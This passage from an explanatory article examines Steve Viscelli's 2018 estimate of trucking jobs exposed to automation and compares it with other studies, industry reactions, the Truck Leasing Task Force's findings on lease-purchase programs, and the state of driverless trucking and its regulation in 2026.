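Viscelli projected strong growth in home delivery and more than 100,000 jobs around autonomous truck ports, though he didn't show how he got that number. He thought the truck port jobs would resemble port driving, the hauling of containers to and from ships. An estimated 75,000 people worked as port drivers. In surveys of more than 2,000 of them, drivers averaged 59 hours a week. Over 80 percent were independent contractors, and perhaps 90 percent of those were misclassified. Employees earned about $35,000 a year and contractors $28,783.

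Viscelli had economic reasons for the comparison. A truck that makes only short trips doesn't have to be reliable, so anyone with an old one can enter the business and undercut competitors. Local drivers also spend much of their time waiting, and companies that use contractors don't pay them for that time. He expected Uber-like apps to match drivers with loads, which would reduce empty trips but make it even easier for drivers to underbid each other.

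Local work doesn't have to look like this, however. In the same 2014 survey, local drivers for less-than-truckload companies earned about $57,000 to $61,000, depending on the region. If large carriers ran the truck ports with their own employees, the jobs there might be more like these. Viscelli would probably agree, since he argued that policy would decide how good the new jobs were.

Hourly pay also changes the comparison. Viscelli considers 80-hour weeks common for truckload drivers, and a driver who works them for $46,641 over a full year makes about $11.20 an hour. A port driver paid as an employee makes about $11.40 an hour for 59-hour weeks and goes home at night. A port contractor makes about $9.40. These rough figures suggest that the move to local work would be a clear loss for the 83,000 and for anyone who ended up as a contractor. For many of the 211,000 truckload drivers, it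 might mean a smaller yearly income for far fewer hours.

### Policy proposals

Viscelli's main proposal was a Trucking Innovation and Jobs Council, in which workers, employers, developers and officials would plan retraining, job placement, extra unemployment benefits and early retirement. He suggested paying for it with a per-mile tax on driverless trucks, but gave no rate.

Viscelli also proposed changes to working conditions. He wanted other states to follow a California court ruling that treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. He wanted drivers paid for all their time, including waiting, and suggested state wage boards and industry-wide bargaining to set standards. Companies that hire trucking firms or match drivers with loads would share liability for unpaid wages. Contractors would get the advance notice of mass layoffs that federal law gives employees, and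 the government would ban abusive lease-purchase and training contracts.

Most of these measures address problems that drivers already had, so they would be worth roughly as much if autonomous trucks came late or never. The proposals about the technology are riskier. Viscelli wanted public agencies to favor human-led platoons through research money and purchasing, even though developers had told him that design was harder than it looked. He also wanted agencies to avoid investing in infrastructure that helps automate trucking jobs unless protections were in place.

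### A count without a date

The 294,000 figure counts jobs that existed around 2017, and Viscelli did not say when they would disappear. He later called the figure "a static picture of the existing industry" on the Lex Fridman Podcast and said the technology would change how much freight moves and where. Assuming a static industry is the Jetsons fallacy, and he had warned in 2018 that his own report might contain it.

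Viscelli also gave a separate timeline, the fastest he considered realistic. Pilot projects would run until about 2021, and a few advanced fleets would then start service between truck ports on Interstate 10 in the Southwest. Several thousand autonomous trucks would be operating by 2028. They would spread nationally over the next five years, at first only in some seasons, and largely replace human drivers in long-haul truckload between 2033 and 2043. He thought significant effects on employment were unlikely before 2028. Just before publication, he told Penn Today that it could take 20 years before there were fewer jobs for truckers.

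Some earlier forecasts had put job losses much higher. According to Work Truck, a 2017 report from the International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, included a scenario in which up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million driving jobs in the US and Europe became redundant by 2030.

### Other estimates

Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, also concluded that talk of millions of lost jobs was overstated. They argued that many accounts had misread the official job categories and counted too many truck drivers, that drivers do a lot besides driving, and that long-haul work, the easiest to automate, is a minority of the total. Their upper limit was about 400,000 jobs. They started from all heavy trucks and used a 2002 government survey to estimate how many ran long distances, whereas Viscelli added up drivers at large carriers, which probably explains much of the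 gap between their figure and his. The two studies aren't entirely independent, since Viscelli cited a 2018 draft of theirs, but they reached similar numbers from different data.

Another group of researchers used a 2017 federal survey of freight shipments and, like Viscelli, defined long-haul as more than 150 miles. Trucking Dive reported their conclusion that automation could eventually eliminate "a few hundred thousand" jobs. Their main finding was that driverless trucks would take over up to 94 percent of long-haul drivers' hours if they could use highways everywhere and in all weather, but only 10 percent if they stayed in the southern states. The 94 percent figure overstates the share of the work that would be automated, because the calculation includes drivers' overnight rest and leaves out waiting and loading. But the gap between the two figures indicates how much the effect depends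 on where the trucks can run, which a single total like 294,000 doesn't show.

These researchers disagreed that new local jobs would make up for the lost ones. They calculated that even if cheaper trucking raised demand by half, the extra local driving would offset only about 5 percentage points of the loss. Viscelli's more hopeful count includes home delivery, which may well employ a lot of people but was growing because of online shopping and would have grown without autonomous trucks.

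The lowest number comes from a study for the US Department of Transportation, *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, which modeled the whole economy under slow, medium and fast adoption. FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks* reports the results as at most 11,000 layoffs of long-haul drivers and an average gain of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year across the economy. The layoff figure is compatible with 294,000 because it measures something else. The model assumes that drivers keep quitting at the usual rate, and a carrier that loses most of its drivers every year can shrink by no longer hiring. Most of the 211,000 truckload jobs could disappear that way with few layoffs. This approach would work less well in less-than-truckload, where drivers stay.

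### How the industry responded

A month before Viscelli's report, researchers led by Michigan State University had concluded that automation would affect only a modest number of truck drivers, if any, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study: Automated Vehicles Won't Displace Truck Drivers* (2018). They reasoned that trucks would still need a person for city streets, refueling and docking. Viscelli agreed that people would still be needed for these tasks, but argued that under exit-to-exit automation local drivers could do them, leaving long-haul drivers out of work. The Truth About Cars' *Autonomous Tech Won't Displace Truckers, Biased Studies Claim* (2018) was skeptical of the Michigan study and noted that Uber had made similar claims from its own research.

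The trucking press mostly reported Viscelli's findings without challenging them. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Self-Driving Trucks Could Put Best-Paying Jobs at Risk* (2018) emphasized the danger to less-than-truckload drivers. Fleet Maintenance's *Study projects autonomous trucks could replace nearly 300,000 long-haul drivers* added "in the next 25 years" to Viscelli's job count, which turned it into a forecast with a time limit. In an interview for FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead*, Viscelli complained that people had discussed job losses for years without involving the drivers.

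In *Are Autonomous Trucks Job Killers?*, a column for Heavy Duty Trucking, Lockwood (2018) took up the same point. He had long told drivers not to expect a sudden upheaval and still held that view, but he strongly endorsed the call to give workers and the public a say in how the technology developed. He also mistook the proposed jobs council for one of the six scenarios.

Developers have continued to give a more optimistic account. *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a leaflet from the self-driving truck company Torc, puts the number of long-haul drivers at about 400,000 and promises that automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce. As support, it cites more than 240,000 openings for truck drivers each year through 2033. But the leaflet also puts driver turnover above 70 percent, so many of those openings presumably exist because drivers quit.

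## Research, advice and public views since 2018

### Which self-driving truck gets built

Two years after estimating how many drivers autonomous trucks might replace, Viscelli (2020) argued in an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* that this was the wrong question to start from. Counting lost jobs treats the technology as fixed, he argued, when public policy will determine which self-driving trucks companies build and buy. Legislatures and courts were already fighting over the relevant labor rules, but nobody had linked those fights to automation.

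Viscelli compared two of his six scenarios from 2018. Under exit-to-exit automation, each load needs three trucks, two drivers and as many as three carriers. Much of the benefit goes to the public, while carriers and their customers bear the immediate costs. Under autopilot, one truck and one driver make the whole trip. The driver is also a cheap backup. If a disabled vehicle blocks a lane and the software needs help, an alarm can alert the driver to take the wheel, whereas a truck with no driver needs an expensive remote-control system.

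The comparison depends on how the law treats the hours when the truck drives itself. If they count as rest in the sleeper berth, the truck can keep moving and the company owes the driver no wages for them. If they count as on duty, they use up the driver's daily and weekly hours-of-service limits. The truck would presumably have to park when the driver's hours ran out, so it would travel no further than an ordinary truck despite being expensive. Viscelli thought counting the hours as on duty would most likely make autopilot too expensive.

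In October 2018 a federal court in Arkansas ruled that long-haul drivers were entitled to the minimum wage for at least 16 hours a day. The following July, the Trump administration issued guidance that presumed time in the sleeper berth to be unpaid if the driver had no duties. Minimum-wage law doesn't cover independent contractors, so Viscelli also expected the future of autopilot to depend on laws like California's AB5, which in 2020 made it much harder to treat truckers as contractors.

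This argument is weaker on pay than on hours. At the federal minimum of $7.25, 16 hours comes to $116 a day, or about $42,000 for working every day of the year. Drivers of ordinary truckload trailers already averaged $46,641 in the survey Viscelli used in 2018. A wage ruling would raise the cost of trainees, who he said might get as little as $350 a week, and of any contractors the courts reclassified. The ruling alone wouldn't make autopilot unaffordable, but a rule that forced the truck to park might.

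In 2018 Viscelli called exit-to-exit automation the most likely outcome. By 2020 he expected carriers to choose autopilot unless policy gave them a reason not to. His forecast probably changed because the 2018 report started from what developers were trying to build, while the later essay started from what carriers would find cheapest.

### Deskilling

Viscelli's pessimism about autopilot comes partly from his reading of the industry's history. In the FreightWaves interview *‘When rates really suck and drivers take it on the chin’*, he traced modern trucking automation to Qualcomm's satellite-linked computers. These let managers track and direct drivers from an office, so companies could use drivers who knew less about routes and schedules. Automatic gearboxes later eliminated the need for the double-clutching that Viscelli had to learn in 2005.

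Viscelli expected collision-avoidance software to push wages down, especially at big firms that constantly replace their drivers. Beginners have more serious accidents, and one bad crash can cost a company millions of dollars. Software that prevents these crashes makes the road safer, but it also removes one of the main reasons to pay for experience. Viscelli rejected the idea that working with a computer makes drivers more skilled, since the job once required a knowledge of geography and traffic that many new drivers lack.

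He expected autopilot to continue this trend because the machine would do the high-speed driving. That is less certain, because the driver would still have to handle city streets and loading docks. Viscelli describes these as the complex part of the trip, so the remaining work might take more skill per hour. He would probably answer that the costliest crashes happen at highway speed, and that a company no longer worried about them could still hire beginners.

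He allowed one exception, a driver who leads a platoon of autonomous trucks. The driver would have to judge whether the trucks could handle snow, odd light or unusual traffic, which would require understanding how the system might fail. He compared the job to flying a Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots have to recognize a fault in the automation as well as fly the plane by hand. But companies would have to invest in long-term relationships with skilled drivers, and he thought few besides UPS and some less-than-truckload firms had shown any willingness to do so.

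Developers expect automation to make drivers' jobs better. Farrah (2023), then the executive director of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, wrote in *Fortune* that drivers and autonomous trucks would "thrive together" as demand for freight grew. Torc's leaflet quotes people who moved from trucking or the army into the self-driving business, including a safety driver at the developer Kodiak. These jobs may well be better than long-haul driving, but there are few of them, and a safety driver's job on a route ends once the truck runs without one.

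### The Truck Leasing Task Force

In 2023 Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg appointed Viscelli to the federal Truck Leasing Task Force, according to his Kleinman Center profile. The panel's eight members spent 18 months studying the lease-purchase agreements that Viscelli had criticized in *The Big Rig* and his court reports. Congress had ordered the study in the 2021 infrastructure law. At the third meeting, in January 2024, Viscelli said the worst cases often involved "a misclassified employee who is simply being paid less for their labor", as Schremmer (2024) reported in *Truck Leasing Task Force questions worth of lease-purchase model*.

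Some members initially thought these programs could help drivers become owners. By January 2025, the members unanimously agreed that Congress should ban the programs, as reported in *Findings on Common Leasing Arrangements Available to Drivers of Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2025). The proposed ban covers leases from a carrier or its affiliate, but not ordinary truck loans from independent lenders.

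Much of the evidence came from lawsuits. Nassir Truitt, who drove for the refrigerated carrier TransAm, completed five leases in a row and brought in about a third more revenue than the company's average truck. In 2019 he earned $33,126 after expenses, about half the median for employees in refrigerated trucking. Schneider gave business plans projecting $3,500 a week in revenue to drivers who wanted a lease. The company's trucks brought in nearly that much, but leased drivers got at most 65 percent of it, so a typical driver would fall more than $60,000 a year short of the plan. A manager at another carrier, CRST, testified that on any payday up to half of his drivers might owe the company money, and he once emailed his bosses to celebrate a pay period in which none did.

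The Truck Leasing Task Force concluded that fewer than 1 in 100 lease-purchase participants end up owning the truck. Turnover at TransAm makes this plausible. The company's president testified that it had 140 to 160 lease-purchase trucks. Between early 2018 and September 2021, 4,481 drivers worked in its contractor fleet, most of them in the lease-purchase program. If the number of trucks stayed about the same, that is about 30 drivers per truck, each staying about six weeks on average.

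The evidence from Dart Transit, the only carrier to submit data to the panel in defense of these programs, is harder to interpret. Dart had about 1,500 owner-operators in recent years and averaged 34 truck buyouts a year over two decades, but didn't say how many drivers took part. For 34 buyouts to be under 1 percent of entrants, more than 3,400 drivers would have to enter the program each year, over twice the size of Dart's whole contractor fleet. Celadon's contractors did turn over that fast in late 2016, but the task force took that figure from Viscelli's expert report for the drivers suing the company. The panel's findings therefore do not independently confirm his earlier work. Carriers that drivers sue may also be worse than average.

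The American Trucking Associations complained that the panel had too few industry members. Its vice president for workforce policy, Nathan Mehrens, said in Transport Topics' *Task Force Critical of Truck Lease-Purchase Deals* that some drivers had started with almost nothing and built substantial businesses through lease-purchase. At least two of the panel's eight members came from the industry, including the chairman, who represented carriers, and both signed the recommendation.

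A reader survey by the trade magazine Overdrive was more favorable, finding that carriers' programs had been "meaningful" for at least half of the operators who leased. But most Overdrive readers still work in trucking, so the survey probably missed many operators who failed and left. The two samples are likely biased in opposite directions, and nobody collects the national figures that would settle the question. The task force wanted carriers to keep those records if Congress did not ban the programs.

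In September 2025 Representative Julia Brownley of California introduced the *Predatory Truck Leasing Prevention Act of 2025*, which would prohibit "predatory" truck-leasing programs. A similar ban then went into a much larger highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. According to CCJ's *Proposed highway bill takes aim at 'predatory' lease-purchase agreements*, the Department of Transportation would have two years to issue the ban and one year to make carriers record drivers' pay and how many drivers complete a lease or buy a truck. The bill defines a predatory program as one in which the carrier controls the driver's work, pay and debts, and the driver builds no equity or has to give it up. This definition is narrower than the task force asked for, and a carrier might escape the ban by granting drivers a little equity.

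The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association welcomed the leasing ban. Jim Mullen, president of the Truckload Carriers Association, doubted that the federal truck-safety agency had the authority or the means to enforce it. Congress had still not passed the bill in November 2026. That month, in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) of the advocacy group Transportation for America urged the next Congress to drop it. His objections concerned transportation policy more broadly, but starting over would also reopen the question of the leasing ban. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that the incoming Democratic leader on the House transportation committee had resisted such calls.

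### Amazon, a second book and a 2026 interview

Viscelli's Kleinman Center profile lists two current research topics, self-driving trucks and Amazon's effect on package delivery. It gives no findings from the Amazon work, which follows from his earlier forecasts. He told FreightWaves that online shopping could change freight as much as big retailers' supply chains had after deregulation. In 2018 he expected home delivery to provide many of the jobs that would offset losses on the highway, so the quality of delivery jobs matters a great deal to his argument.

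When Viscelli appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2021, he was planning a second book, then titled *Driverless: Autonomous Trucks and the Future of the American Trucker*. His Kleinman profile, updated in 2023 or later, mentions only *The Big Rig*, so the second book had probably not come out by then.

Viscelli discussed self-driving trucks again in a June 2026 Penn Today Q&A about diesel prices. His main concern, which he had also raised in 2018, was that they would take freight from the railroads and increase fuel use. He estimated that rail is 10 to 20 percent cheaper than trucking and that drivers account for a third of long-haul costs. By those estimates, a load that costs $100 by truck would cost $80 to $90 by rail and about $67 by truck without the labor cost. He warned that the extra trucks would also add to congestion and wear out roads and bridges.

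The $67 figure excludes the cost of the technology. Goldman Sachs expected that driverless trucks would not become cheaper per mile than human-driven ones until 2028, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026), although the developer Bot Auto said its trucks were already cheaper on one Houston-to-Dallas route. The threat to rail is therefore likely to come later and be smaller at first than Viscelli's figures suggest.

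He again proposed having a human driver lead a driverless truck, but gave no new estimate of job losses or new timeline. He complained that after ten years of headlines about self-driving technology, the country had "no significant policy" to respond to its effects or shape them.

### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Black (2026), in *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads*, reported that Aurora, Kodiak, Bot Auto and Gatik had begun carrying commercial freight in trucks with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Aurora is the closest to what Viscelli had in mind in 2018. Heavy Duty Trucking's *The Major Autonomous News No One is Talking About* (2026) reported that Aurora was operating 10 driverless routes by March, with runs of up to 1,000 miles. A human limited to 11 hours of driving would need two days for a 1,000-mile trip. In October, Fung's *The Most Polite Trucker in America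 Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (2026) described Aurora's trucks in heavy traffic on the 240 miles of Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston.

Kodiak had 35 trucks running with no one in the cab at the end of June, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. They worked in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, while the company was still preparing its system for long-haul highways. Trucks on Volvo's new route between Dallas and Houston carried a safety driver, and NAM's *Volvo Autonomous Solutions Starts Autonomous Route in Texas* (2026) gave early 2027 as the target for removing drivers on some highways.

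These numbers are well behind the fastest timeline Viscelli considered realistic in 2018, in which the first services would start in the Southwest soon after 2021 and several thousand trucks would be running by 2028. In February 2026 Aurora planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to CCJ, and Volvo expected to run over 300 autonomous trucks by the end of 2027. The industry would have to grow roughly tenfold in two years to reach several thousand. Viscelli was right that services would start in the Southwest, and so far he has been right about jobs, since he expected no significant effect before 2028. Even if each of 200 trucks did the work of three drivers, they would replace about 0.3 percent of the 211,000 truckload jobs he considered exposed.

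His 2020 forecast has been less accurate. He expected carriers to choose autopilot unless governments adopted the policies he thought necessary to prevent it. Governments have not adopted them, but the leading developers have still removed the driver. A driverless Volvo that the company showed a reporter had an empty space where the bed would be, according to Michigan Public's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers* (2025). Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, writes that the industry does not want to settle for trucks that need a person aboard to take over.

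This doesn't refute Viscelli's reasoning about costs. He thought a straightforward reading of the hours-of-service rules would count time in a self-driving truck as on duty, which would make autopilot the expensive choice. Fong reports that a federal crackdown on licenses for foreign drivers and stricter English requirements have reduced the supply of drivers and raised wages, making it more attractive to remove the driver altogether.

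Developers are also moving away from truck ports. They began with pilot runs between hubs, where human drivers took over the trailers, but are now moving to direct runs between customers' sites, according to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*. They say this fits existing freight networks better. In Viscelli's terms, this is a shift from exit-to-exit to facility-to-facility automation, which he had expected only where terminals were right next to an exit. If it continues, many of the 100,000 or more jobs he projected around truck ports may never exist, because direct runs would not need a local driver at either end.

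That depends on whether trucks can manage local streets. Nearly everyone Viscelli consulted in 2018 thought this was decades away, but for some local trips it took less than one decade. Black rode in a Gatik truck between two stores in Denison, Texas, with the company's chief engineer beside him and the driver's seat empty. Over eight miles, the truck made a wide turn out of a parking lot, slowed for a pedestrian on the shoulder and went through several stoplights. But it was a 30-foot box truck on a short run. A full tractor-trailer needs much more room to turn, and a truckload carrier may send it to a different warehouse every day. Gatik's service suggests that companies can automate regular local routes, but it is weaker evidence that they can do without local drivers in general.

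### State and federal rules

Regulators have mostly been making it easier to use driverless trucks. The US Department of Transportation now lets a stopped driverless truck use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead of the triangles a driver would set out on the road. In October 2026 it published plans to move automated vehicles, including trucks, from limited to broader use, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*. These measures deal with where and how the trucks may run, so they don't address Viscelli's complaint that nobody is planning for the workers.

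In April 2026, California, which had kept driverless heavy trucks off its roads, opened the way to testing them. This matters to developers because driverless trucks could eventually run between the warehouses east of Los Angeles and Texas. The Teamsters sued the state, and Carscoops gave the union's estimate of the jobs at risk in the headline *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026). If that figure is for California alone, it exceeds the total of roughly 145,000 jobs that Viscelli found required a license for the largest trucks in the state. A union victory in court might not last, because the highway bill that contains the leasing ban would also override state laws on autonomous trucks.
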